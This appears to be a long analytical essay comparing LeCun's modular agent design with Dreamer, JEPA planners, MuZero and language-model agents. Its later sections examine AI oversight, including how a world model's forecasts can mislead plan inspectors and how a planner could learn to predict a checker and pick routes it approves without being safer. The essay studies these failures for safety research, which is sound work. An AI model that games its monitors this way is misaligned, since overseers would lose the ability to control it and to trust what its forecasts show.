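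The actor learns from imagined sequences. The program starts from a remembered state, the actor picks an action, and the world model predicts the result. After about 15 such steps, the critic estimates the value of everything that would follow. The actor then becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher total:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is 0.997. The same reward signal connects all three networks, since the world model predicts it, the critic adds it up and the actor learns to increase it.

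The reward has much less influence on what the world model learns. Hafner and colleagues compared two restricted versions of the program on 14 tasks. One version kept errors in predicting reward and value from shaping the world model's representations, and the other did the same for errors in reconstructing the program's observations. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction errors, which are unrelated to the task. This fits LeCun's view that reward plays a relatively minor role in training, even in a system whose actions all serve a reward.

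DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and robot control. Its best-known test is obtaining a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires gathering materials and making increasingly advanced tools, from wood to stone to iron. The program received one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, including the diamond, and small rewards or penalties for gaining or losing health. It had no recordings of human play to learn from.

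After 100 million training steps, or about 100 days of game time, all ten DreamerV3 agents had found at least one diamond, while none of the agents trained with three other methods had. DreamerV3's average score was 9.1 points, against 7.1 for the best of the other methods. However, it was still obtaining diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes at that stage, and this rate is a better guide to its reliability than whether each agent ever found one.

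The formula for R also shows how far ahead the agent was working. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond, which is 24,000 steps at 20 steps per second. A reward that far away has a weight of 0.997^24,000, which is effectively zero. Even a reward one minute away counts for only about 3% as much as an immediate one. At the start of an episode, the agent is therefore effectively working towards the next item or two for which the designers have set a reward, rather than towards the diamond, although the series of items leads there.

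DreamerV3 is a single agent while it trains, but it is more short-sighted than its results suggest. If the delivery robot had the same discount factor γ and made 20 decisions per second, a reward for a delivery ten minutes away would barely affect its behaviour. The robot would need intermediate rewards for reaching the lift and the right floor.

The program also doesn't plan while it plays. The actor chooses each action directly from the current state, as in LeCun's Mode-1, and uses the world model only to learn. If a game update moved iron ore to the hilltops, a frozen copy of the actor would keep digging for it. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the agent is therefore the program together with its training process.

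### Dreamer 4 follows a supplied list

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a much larger successor, Dreamer 4. Its world model is a transformer with two billion parameters, including the part that compresses the video. During training, the world model first learns to predict what happens in 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. The system then learns to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict when a task will earn a reward. Finally, the actor practises inside the world model, without contact with the real game.

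The designers keep the world model's predictions separate from the agent's aims in two ways. They prevent information about the current task from reaching the predictions, so the same action in the same situation leads to the same prediction whatever the agent's goal. They also freeze the transformer during the third phase and train only the small networks that choose actions and estimate value.

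The actor's objective in this phase has two parts. The first makes the actor's choice in each imagined state more likely if things turned out better than the critic predicted and less likely if they turned out worse, regardless of the size of the difference. The second penalises the actor for departing from what it learned by imitating how people play, so Dreamer 4 does not purely maximise reward.

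In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An earlier agent from OpenAI, which learned from about 100 times as much recorded play, never made even a wooden pickaxe. Practice inside the world model helped most with the hardest steps. Before this practice, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 17% of episodes and obtained no diamonds.

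The diamond results of the two Dreamer programs come from different tests, though they look similar. DreamerV3 played in the real game during training, saw a count of the items it carried and could craft an item with a single command. Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings and had to use the mouse and keyboard like a human player.

Dreamer 4 also had help with the order of the steps. During the test, it received subtasks one at a time from a list of 25, which began with mining ten logs and crafting 20 planks and ended with mining diamonds. In LeCun's design, the configurator divides a task into subgoals, but here the researchers did so in advance. Hafner and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of such goals to future work, along with long-term memory. The world model currently remembers only the last 9.6 seconds, so a player who looks away for longer may find that the predicted landscape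 has changed.

Dreamer 4 is more like a service than DreamerV3 is, because it works through a list of subtasks. Each subtask is a request with a clear end, and the agent has no reason of its own to make a furnace when the current subtask is to make planks. It still chooses actions for their expected effect on the current subtask, and it can take thousands of actions before it finishes the list.

### Robots that plan towards a picture

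LeCun's 2022 paper proposed a hierarchy of predictive models but did not specify a concrete training objective or learning algorithm, as *VJEPA* (2026) points out. Several groups have since built planners around JEPA, LeCun's architecture for predicting representations instead of images. These planners come closer to Mode-2 than Dreamer does because they compare simulated plans before acting.

The best-known example on real robots is V-JEPA 2-AC. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), its developers first trained a model on more than one million hours of internet video that included no robot actions. They then used fewer than 62 hours of robot video to teach it how actions change the camera image. The system controlled real robot arms without a reward or training on the task. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that it worked in new environments on tasks that involve grasping objects, using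 subgoals that people supplied. The ratio of video to robot data fits LeCun's expectation that a world model can learn most of what it needs by watching.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, reduce the design to two trained modules. An encoder with about five million parameters turns each camera image into 192 numbers, and a predictor with about ten million parameters estimates how an action will change them. Both can train together on one graphics processor in a few hours. To give the system a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder converts the picture into a representation z_g, and the planner scores each sequence of actions by its squared distance from that goal:

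C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

In this formula, ẑ_H is the representation that the world model predicts after the last action. The planner draws many random action sequences, keeps the best ones, draws new sequences that resemble them and repeats. As in other model-predictive control, it then carries out only the first few actions before it plans again. Making a full plan takes less than a second and is up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, an earlier planner that uses a large pretrained vision model. LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block into place and slightly worse at moving a cube with a simulated arm.

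LeWorldModel's cost contains no drives and no critic. Once the block is where the goal picture shows it, the cost is close to zero and nothing prompts the system to act further. A new goal picture changes its behaviour immediately, without retraining. The world model stays fixed during planning, so if someone made the table slippery, the system would keep mispredicting how far the block slides. Each new observation would reveal the error, but the system would not learn from it.

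A picture can also be a poor way to specify a goal, because it includes irrelevant details. Suppose a dispatcher gives the delivery robot a photograph taken outside room 312 in the evening. The robot represents the photograph as (10.0, 0.2), where the first number is the position along the corridor in metres and the second is the brightness of the light. One plan reaches the door under bright lights, at (10.0, 0.9), and its squared distance from the goal is 0.7² = 0.49. Another stops 60 centimetres short of the door in dim light, at (9.4, 0.2), and its squared distance is 0.6² = 0.36. The robot chooses the second plan because its squared distance is smaller, even though only the first reaches the door.

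### Learning what to leave out of the goal

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulated maze, where the goal picture shows a four-legged robot in one particular pose. The lowest level of their hierarchy represents leg positions, so a plan that brings the body to the right place can still score poorly if the legs are in the wrong position. The higher levels learn to retain the robot's location and leave out the legs, which move too quickly to predict over longer periods.

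To measure how much this helps, the researchers changed only the representation in which a single-level planner measured its distance to the goal, leaving the planner and its predictions the same. The planner in a two-level model succeeded in 31% of trials when it used the second level's representation, compared with 18% for the ordinary single-level system. Planning at both levels raised success to 39%, so both the better measure of distance and the division into shorter stages contributed.

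Adding levels did not always help. A fourth level lowered success in the maze from 73% to 63%. The three-level planner performed poorly on the block-pushing task, probably because the short recordings provided too little data to train the upper levels.

A test on recordings of real robots produced a more worrying failure. Each recording showed a robot arm moving in a different room. The room stayed the same during a recording, so it was easy to predict, whereas the arm's movements depended on its actions. The encoder learned to represent the room and ignore the arm, and the system's plans were no better than leaving the arm still. The researchers fixed this by also training the system to work out which action caused the change between two successive states. Adding a second level improved the plans further. The researchers measured success by comparing each planned path with the one a human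 operator had taken, and no robot has yet carried out the plans.

Like the encoder that omits the shine of a wet floor, this one would have disabled a hard-wired cost, because a cost meant to keep the arm away from people would have received no information about them.

### Adding a policy to the planner

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy and a world model together on the same recordings. The two share an encoder, so its representation has to be useful both for choosing actions and for predicting their results. The policy can act directly, or it can propose several plans. In the second case, the system simulates the plans, adjusts them to bring their predicted results closer to the goal picture, and carries out the start of the best one.

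This system is the closest of the group to the actor in LeCun's design, which can act by habit or use a habit as a first proposal for the planner. Across ten simulated tasks, it reached the goal in 93.5% of trials, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. The gap was largest on a task that involves moving an object between two robot arms, where the system succeeded in 83% of trials and LeWorldModel in 3%. On four tasks, the system produced about 52 plans per second, while LeWorldModel produced fewer than two.

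In most of these tests, the goal was 25 steps away in the recording. When Fu and colleagues moved it to 100 steps on four of the tasks, average success was 46% for their system and 11% for LeWorldModel. A good policy evidently shortens the search, but their system still failed more than half the time at the longer distance.

The table compares these systems with LeCun's design.

| Part of LeCun's design | DreamerV3 in Minecraft | Dreamer 4 | LeWorldModel, LeWAM and H-JEPA |
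|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Trained encoder | Trained video compressor | Trained encoder |
| World model | Predicts states and rewards | Predicts video in compressed form | Predicts representations; H-JEPA does so at several timescales |
| Intrinsic cost | Designers' reward for 12 items and health | Learned prediction of success at the current task | Distance to a goal picture |
| Critic | Trained | Trained | None |
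| Short-term memory | Internal state of the world model | Last 9.6 seconds | Recent observations |
| Actor | Policy | Policy | Search; LeWAM also has a policy |
| Configurator | None | Supplied list of 25 subtasks | None; upper levels of H-JEPA set subgoals for lower ones |

DreamerV3's health reward is the closest in the table to one of LeCun's permanent drives. It resembles a robot's penalty for damage, but it has so little weight that an agent would have to lose 100 hearts, the game's units of health, to cancel out the reward for one item. Hafner and colleagues did not investigate whether the health reward was useful.

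In the JEPA planners, a person supplies the goal for every task. A delivery robot built like LeWorldModel would drive until its camera image matched the dispatcher's photograph, then wait for another photograph. While driving to room 312, it would be an agent, because it would choose its route based on the result it expected. But it would have no objective that lasted from one delivery to the next, so it would be much more like Drexler's services than the agent LeCun describes.

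These systems show that separately defined modules can produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour when the agent ranks its actions or plans by a single quantity. They provide almost no evidence about how a modular agent with permanent drives and a trained configurator would behave, because none of them had either.

### LeCun's company

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to start AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which develops world models. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new investment. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and would not release a product within three months, as a typical start-up might (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). One of its first partners was Nabla, a French digital health company that LeBrun had co-founded.

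LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reported at the time of the funding that AMI Labs had no product or research result in its own name, and described its intended market as industry, including robots and self-driving cars. Six months later the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, who did not discuss product plans. His comments appear in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

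The H-JEPA paper from October 2026 comes with code and lists AMI Labs as the affiliation of two of its co-authors, LeCun and Rabbat. It covers only the perception, prediction and planning parts of the 2022 design, and the company has not announced a system that combines all six modules.

### A planner made of language-model modules

Taylor Webb, Shanka Subhra Mondal and Ida Momennejad designed a planning system in which each module is a language model with its own instructions. They first described it in the preprint *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) and published it in *Nature Communications* in 2025. One module divides the task into subgoals, and another proposes moves. Others check whether a move breaks the rules, predict the state it would lead to, evaluate that state and determine whether the system has reached a subgoal. The researchers based these roles on functions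 that neuroscientists attribute to different parts of the prefrontal cortex and neighbouring areas.

One of their tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need seven moves and four need 15. The researchers reported that their modular planner did better than the same language model given the puzzle directly.

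A checking module could make a long run of legal moves much more likely. Suppose a language model proposes a legal move 90% of the time. The probability of seven legal moves in a row is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Now suppose a second module accepts every legal move, catches nine out of ten illegal ones, and triggers another proposal whenever it catches one. Of all proposals, 90% are legal and accepted, and 1% are illegal but get through, so 0.90 / 0.91, or about 99%, of accepted moves are legal. The probability of seven legal moves in a row rises to about 93%. The moves also have to be good, which is what the prediction and evaluation modules are for.

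The planner is an unusually clear example of a goal-directed system made of services. Each module handles one kind of request and returns a result, and the same language model can fill every role. The modules do not train together, and no numerical objective connects them. The goal is a description of the final position, which the program passes from module to module. Changing this description changes the sequence of moves but not the function of any module. The system is still bounded, because it stops when it solves the puzzle or runs out of attempts.

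The puzzle is a less useful test of current language models, at least when they can write and run code. They can then solve it with a short recursive program that moves all but the largest disc out of the way, moves the largest disc, and puts the others back on top. Writing this program requires knowing a standard algorithm more than being able to plan 15 moves ahead.

### General language models with tools

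The most capable agents of 2026 are each built around a general language model that works in a loop with tools, rather than around Dreamer's three networks or LeCun's six modules. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model uses to produce its next command. By late 2026 such agents can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. If they have anything like a separate world model or critic, it developed inside the network during training and was not designed.

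This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot plan at length. LeCun has been one of its main advocates, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he was still calling these models a dead end at a conference in July. In earlier talks he gave a mathematical argument. A language model produces text one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

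P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

The weak point of LeCun's argument is its assumption that an agent can't recover from errors. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and correct the line. The error rate per token then matters much less than whether the agent detects its mistakes before they become hard to fix. LeCun's formula is a better fit for long tasks without such feedback.

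LeCun's own planners have the same problem. Maes and colleagues write that prediction errors accumulate as their world model simulates further ahead, and that planning is still limited to short horizons. To limit these errors, their system replans after every few actions. A language-model agent does much the same when it tests a program after each change. Both depend on feedback from outside the network to keep errors from building up.

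LeCun could still be right about physical tasks, in which actions are continuous and many mistakes can't be reversed. The Dreamer papers offer two direct comparisons in Minecraft. In the first, Hafner and colleagues trained Gemma 3, a general text-and-image model, to imitate recorded players using a mouse and keyboard. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Dreamer 4 reached 17% when it too learned only by imitation, although Gemma 3's earlier training had used far more data and computation. Dreamer 4's final result was 29%, but this comparison is less fair because Dreamer 4 had also practised inside a world model and Gemma 3 had not.

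The second comparison is with Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that Voyager obtained items about as advanced as DreamerV3's. However, Voyager gave high-level commands to software written for Minecraft, which handled the detailed movements. Together, the two cases suggest that language models were already fairly good at deciding what to do next, while a world model trained on video helped more with carrying out those decisions. Both cases involve older language models, so they are weak evidence about those of late 2026.

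The planners in the JEPA family don't settle the matter either. V-JEPA 2-AC controlled real robot arms, but people supplied its subgoals. LeWorldModel and LeWAM have only about 15 and 17 million parameters, and their planning tests used simulated robots and mostly covered tens of steps. Language-model agents are much larger and work mostly with text and code. A fair test would give both kinds of agent the same robot, camera and long task, such as delivering a dozen parcels in a building neither had seen before.

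Byrnes has also doubted that language models can carry out long plans, and the same results are evidence against a broad version of that doubt. They do not contradict his theory of the brain, since a language model can succeed without resembling the brain. But they do weaken the case for expecting highly capable agents to have separate learning and steering parts. His warnings about innate drives would then apply mainly to systems that developers have not yet built.

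The success of language-model agents also weakens the argument that advanced AI will be bounded because it will have specialised parts like the brain. The leading agents have become capable without copying the brain's division of labour. They usually receive their tasks from people, as LeWorldModel does, but the instruction may be as broad as "make this program faster", and the agent then works for hours, choosing its own subgoals. Such an agent has no cost module to adjust, so an engineer who wanted to limit it would have to start with the task, the tools and the running time.

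## Whether modules keep to their roles under training

LeCun's design appeals to people who work on safety largely because it has labelled parts, which a language-model agent lacks, that an engineer can examine to find out what the agent will do next. If the world model only predicts and the critic only evaluates, anyone who can read the world model's forecast can see what the agent is about to bring about. This depends on each module keeping the role the design assigns it after training.

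### Checking a plan before the robot acts

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post written soon after LeCun's paper, argues that if researchers can decode the world model's hidden states, they can see each plan's predicted outcome and reject any plan whose predicted outcome includes a catastrophe. The discussion below the post adds that the design gives a causal explanation for every planned action, namely that the agent expected it to lead to a particular low-cost state. A network that turns camera images directly into wheel commands gives no such explanation.

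In the delivery robot, a separate program could check the predicted states after the planner chooses a route and before the wheels move. If the route passes within 20 centimetres of a crowd, the program would reject it and the planner would search again. This check doesn't depend on understanding why the planner preferred that route.

Habits are harder to check because in Mode-1 the policy module chooses an action without first running the world model. A designer could run the world model for a step or two before each habitual action, but this would lose some of the speed that habits are meant to provide.

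The post's author acknowledges that a powerful agent could learn to model the checks and avoid them, but thinks the design still gives the defender a big advantage. A commenter expected interpretation to be extraordinarily hard in this design and even harder in others. The author does not settle how cleanly the modules will be separated. If developers train the whole system together, the world model or the configurator might learn its own policies, and the forecast would then no longer account for everything the agent does.

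### What a cost gradient can change

LeCun writes that the gradient of the cost can pass back through the world model, the actor and perception "for planning, reasoning, and learning". Planning and learning use this gradient differently. Let a be an action, θ the adjustable weights of the world model, and s the state it predicts. The chain rule gives two results:

∂C/∂a = (∂C/∂s)(∂s/∂a)

∂C/∂θ = (∂C/∂s)(∂s/∂θ)

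The actor uses the first to find a better action without changing the world model. The second shows how to change the world model so that the same action is predicted to turn out better. Training that followed it would bias the world model's predictions toward favorable outcomes.

Suppose a long trip really leaves the robot with a hunger of 0.8, and training minimises the squared error of the forecast h plus λ times the forecast itself:

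L = (h − 0.8)² + λh

The minimum is at h = 0.8 − λ/2, so the world model forecasts 0.7 when λ is 0.2 and 0.5 when λ is 0.6. Long trips then look better than they are, both to the planner and to anyone who inspects the plan.

In LeCun's description, each module has its own error to reduce. The world model learns by predicting observations, the critic by matching stored costs, and the policy module by copying the planner. Engineers can enforce this separation by blocking the cost gradient before it reaches the world model's weights. After a reader pointed out that LeCun's paper never proposes training all the modules end to end, the forum post's author removed a statement that it does. The author still expects some joint training, because the configurator has to learn how to adjust the other modules and could hardly do so if they were interchangeable black boxes.

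A milder kind of joint training adjusts the world model to reduce the error in predicting the cost, rather than the cost itself. This does not push the world model toward optimistic predictions, but it does affect which features of the world the model represents. The best-studied example is the game-playing program MuZero.

### What MuZero's model represents

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three connected functions. The first turns observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. The third estimates the value of a hidden state and outputs a policy for it. A tree search uses all three to choose a move, with 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

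Training takes a recorded stretch of play, runs the model through the same actions for five steps and adds up the errors:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + penalty on large weights

Every part of the model learns from this one sum. No term in the sum compares a hidden state with the board or the screen, so the hidden states need not contain enough information to reconstruct either. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can in effect invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning.

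MuZero's developers trained its parts together because a system that learns its representation and model separately from planning can't adjust them to suit the planner, and modelling errors may compound. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although AlphaZero had the rules of the games built in. It also outscored the previous best Atari program in 42 of 57 games. Developers who keep modules apart to make them readable may therefore give up some performance, although other methods also work, such as Dreamer's, in which the world model reconstructs the agent's observations.

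Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain what such a model has to get right. Planning with values relies on a calculation known as the Bellman operator. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, it gives the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

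Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in the set, even if the models differ in every other way.

Suppose that turning left at a junction takes the delivery robot to the lobby or the kitchen with equal probability. The lobby has a value of 0.9 and the kitchen 0.3, so with no immediate reward and no discounting, the turn is worth 0.6. A model that always predicts the post room, which has a value of 0.6, gives the same answer, so the planner would lose nothing by using it here. But an inspector would see a forecast of a room that the turn never leads to. If the lobby usually holds ten people and the other two rooms are empty, the true expected number of people is five but the forecast is zero, so a crowd check based on the forecast would pass the plan.

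Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only a perfect model can remain. In a building with ten rooms and four possible actions, a table of transition probabilities has 360 free numbers. Their bound implies that matching two independent functions under every action leaves at most 320 free, and matching ten leaves none. A model that matches several functions also matches every weighted sum of them.

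This suggests a remedy for the post room. If the designers also train the model to predict the number of people nearby, the false forecast no longer fits. Inspectors can then trust its forecasts of people more, but they still can't assume it is right about wet floors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly describes value-aware models as correct about value even when they are wrong about the full range of observations.

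Trained MuZero models are also hard to inspect in other ways. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that a series of hidden states predicted by the model usually diverges from the hidden states it computes from real observations. An engineer who learned to decode the states computed from observations might therefore misread the predicted ones. Ordinary training does not force the two to agree, so the paper also proposes regularising the model.

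He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model at least predicts value accurately. They trained 30 agents on a pole-balancing task, 30 on a lunar-landing game and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards the models predicted with those the real games gave. The models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and they were less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero still played well partly because its learned policy steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

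This is a problem for plan inspection, because an inspector most needs an accurate forecast when the plan is unusual. The three test environments were small and deterministic, so it is unknown how large the problem would be in a robot. The problem comes from a lack of data about actions the agent has rarely taken, so it would also affect a world model trained only on observations.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, choosing moves from its policy network alone. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. Researchers have since found a network that learned to do its own search.

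### Planning in a network with no planner

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that learns to play it well from reward alone. The network has an encoder, a stack of recurrent layers and an output for the next move, but no built-in world model or search procedure. It solves more puzzles when it has extra time before its first move, which made researchers suspect that it was planning.

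*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a version with three layers that each run three times per move. The paper counts a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions.

They first guessed two concepts that such a plan might use: the direction from which the player will next step onto a given square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read these concepts from the network's internal activity at that square. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to compute the answer itself. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the puzzle.

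The predictions decoded across the whole grid formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked short route with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate.

A readable plan might still have no influence on behaviour, so the researchers tested whether changing the plan changed what the network did. They built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probes' vector for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

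| Intervention | Success with the probes' vectors, by layer | Success with random vectors, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the longer route | 94.6%, 90.1%, 98.8% | 33.7%, 29.8%, 27.8% |
| Player pushes a box along the longer route | 56.2%, 72.7%, 80.6% | 31.5%, 30.9%, 4.1% |

Results with random vectors varied widely between attempts, but the gap is large in most cases, which is good evidence that the network acts on the plans the probes decode.

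In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanism in a similar network. They inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state, each storing one number per square, and identified 59 that hold the plan. For instance, high activity in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Clearing the contents of the 59 plan channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also cleared a random 37 of the plan channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3%.

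The weights between these channels extend a path by one square at a time, so they encode how each push changes a box's position. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model, which is what a world model provides. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps. Another path can then replace it. Using this understanding of the mechanism, the researchers strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, and a network trained on 10 × 10 grids then solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other independently trained networks.

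A trained system can contain a planner that its architecture diagram omits. LeCun's policy module is meant to react without planning, but he allows it a sophisticated structure and access to memory. If it also had time for several internal steps, it might learn to search. Its plans would not pass through the world model, so a program that checked the world model's forecasts would miss them.

The same studies are also encouraging for plan inspection, since the researchers read and changed plans in a network that nobody had designed to be readable. Sokoban made this much easier because each square of the puzzle has its own place in the network, and a plan consists of a few possible directions per square. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in another type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in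 a generic environment.

### Whether a module can acquire its own goal

The Sokoban network learned to plan because planning earned reward, so it stayed within its role of winning. This differs from a case in which a world model departed from its role. Alignment researchers use the term mesa-optimiser for a learned system that itself searches for ways to satisfy some objective, which may differ from the training objective. Commenters on the forum post disagreed about whether LeCun's modules might become mesa-optimisers.

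Byrnes was moderately optimistic that the world model and the value function could each keep to its own role, because designers can tailor the structure and learning algorithm of each quite narrowly to its job. He gives his reasons in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, which concerns a world model that is part of a larger agent and learns only from prediction errors.

One reason is that a model trained to predict can't reduce its error by changing the world to fit its guess, because the answer already exists when it guesses. The next camera image has arrived, or the next word is already in the file. Another is that backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, follows only the intended steps of the calculation. If a model stumbled on a way to corrupt the computer's memory and improve its score, trial-and-error learning would strengthen the trick, whereas backpropagation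 would be as likely to lose it as to keep it.

Byrnes expects optimisers to arise inside world models. For example, a model might search among several interpretations of an image and choose the most promising. If it judged them by a flawed standard, it would make bad predictions until training corrected it. He considers this a failure of capability rather than a danger. The danger would come from a model that chose its internal steps for their effects on the outside world, but he sees nothing in prediction training that rewards even the beginnings of this behaviour.

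A critic in the comments replied that training might produce such a model without directly rewarding it, because a general planner with some goal of its own could be the simplest system that predicts well. Byrnes answered that a model that cannot plan in the real world should be simpler still and would predict just as well. The critic replied that the abilities needed for good prediction, such as building models and searching over strategies, may already make a system able to plan. Byrnes disagreed but said he was not very certain. The delivery robot's world model, for example, may need to represent a cleaner's plans to predict where the cleaner will go next, and it is hard to measure how far representing a planner is from being one.

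One commenter argued that training tends to produce optimisers because they outperform the alternatives, but that LeCun's system already has one and would gain less from a second. Another replied that each module has its own job and could do it better by optimising something. Both points seem right. An explicit planner reduces the benefit of hiding another planner for the whole task in the world model, but it doesn't reduce the benefit of searching for better predictions, which is the kind of search that Byrnes considers harmless.

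His argument is weaker for the critic. As he notes, when a value function is trained in the usual way, the agent estimates the value of a state, acts on the estimate, and only then corrects it against the results. The critic's estimate therefore affects the results later used to correct it. The argument also depends on the modules being trained separately. LeCun and two co-authors have proposed an evolution-inspired outer loop for part of a later design. A loop like this, which keeps the best-performing whole agents, would favour any change to a module that improved the agent's performance, whether or not the change fitted the module's intended role.

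Byrnes says he is slightly optimistic, and much more so about models made of explicit, connected variables than about deep neural networks, where unintended calculations could be hidden in a middle layer. LeCun's world model is a deep neural network. Byrnes also says proving the world model safe would be an "infinitesimal step" towards a safe agent. He expects the whole agent to be dangerously misaligned by default, even if every module keeps to its role.

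### Reading a model that keeps learning

Inspectors would also have to interpret the millions of constantly changing entries that make Byrnes unwilling to rely on interpretability alone. At ten minutes each, a million entries would take one person about 80 years of full-time work. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he adds that people might never understand some of them, such as the thousands of unspoken rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson uses. A company that kept pausing its system to reanalyse it might lose to a less careful competitor. Byrnes thinks these problems would remain even if such a model proved easier to interpret than a language model.

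A plan checker, however, needs to read only the few quantities its rules mention, such as the distance to the nearest person, and engineers can repeatedly test those readings against real measurements.

Checking can also distort a model that is still learning. Byrnes gives the example of investors who secretly read a model's share-price forecasts and buy whenever it predicts a rise. Their purchases push prices up, so forecasts of a fall often turn out wrong while forecasts of a rise seldom do, and the model gradually stops predicting falls.

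A plan checker could have a similar effect. Suppose 30% of the robot's approaches to a blind corner would end in a collision, and the checker stops the robot whenever the forecast risk is above 10%. If the training data record each stopped approach as one that ended safely, the forecast falls. Once it drops below 10%, the checker lets the robot through, collisions occur and the forecast rises again. The forecast settles at about 10%, with about a third of approaches going ahead, even though the risk of collision on each of those is still 30%.

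Byrnes suggests three ways to avoid this. Engineers can stop training the model before they read its forecasts, keep their decisions from affecting its later data, or include in its data the fact that they read and act on its forecasts. For the robot, the third option would mean recording that the checker's stop caused the safe outcome. The forecast for the corner would then return to 30%, but the world model would also learn to predict the checker. The planner could use those predictions to find routes that the checker will approve, including routes that are no safer.

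## Whether a hand-designed cost can keep the agent under control

A planner that learns which plans its checker approves is working around a limit outside its own cost function. LeCun would build such limits into the cost function so that the planner has no reason to work around them. Byrnes agrees that such an agent has a single source of motivation, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to write a safe cost function for it.

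### Guardrails inside the cost

In his 2023 slides, LeCun divides the agent's objective into a task objective, which measures how far a plan's result is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are immutable terms meant to ensure safety. The task cost applies to the final predicted state, while the guardrails apply to every predicted state on the way there. In a hierarchical planner, each level has its own guardrails. For a plan of H steps, one way to write the total is:

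J = T(s_H) + Σₜ Σₖ gₖ Gₖ(sₜ)

T is the task cost, Gₖ is one of the guardrails, and gₖ is its weight.

Suppose the delivery robot's task cost is the number of minutes a trip takes, and a guardrail adds 5 for each step that brings the robot within half a metre of a person. The lobby route takes two minutes and includes one such step, so its total cost is 7. The back route takes six minutes and passes nobody, so its total cost is 6, and the robot chooses it. If building work lengthens the back route to nine minutes, the lobby route has the lower total cost, and the robot drives past the person.

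A designer can prevent this by rejecting every plan that breaks the rule, whatever the delay, but the robot would then stand still whenever the building was busy. LeCun describes guardrails both as terms in the objective and as constraints, which behave differently when safety conflicts with the task. Either way, the guardrail covers only what the world model predicts.

LeCun presents this as an advantage over language models, which developers make safer mainly by further training. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said the systems he wants would be "controllable and safe by design". At an event Brown University (2026) reported on in April, he said choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences is a very bad method and might be dangerous.

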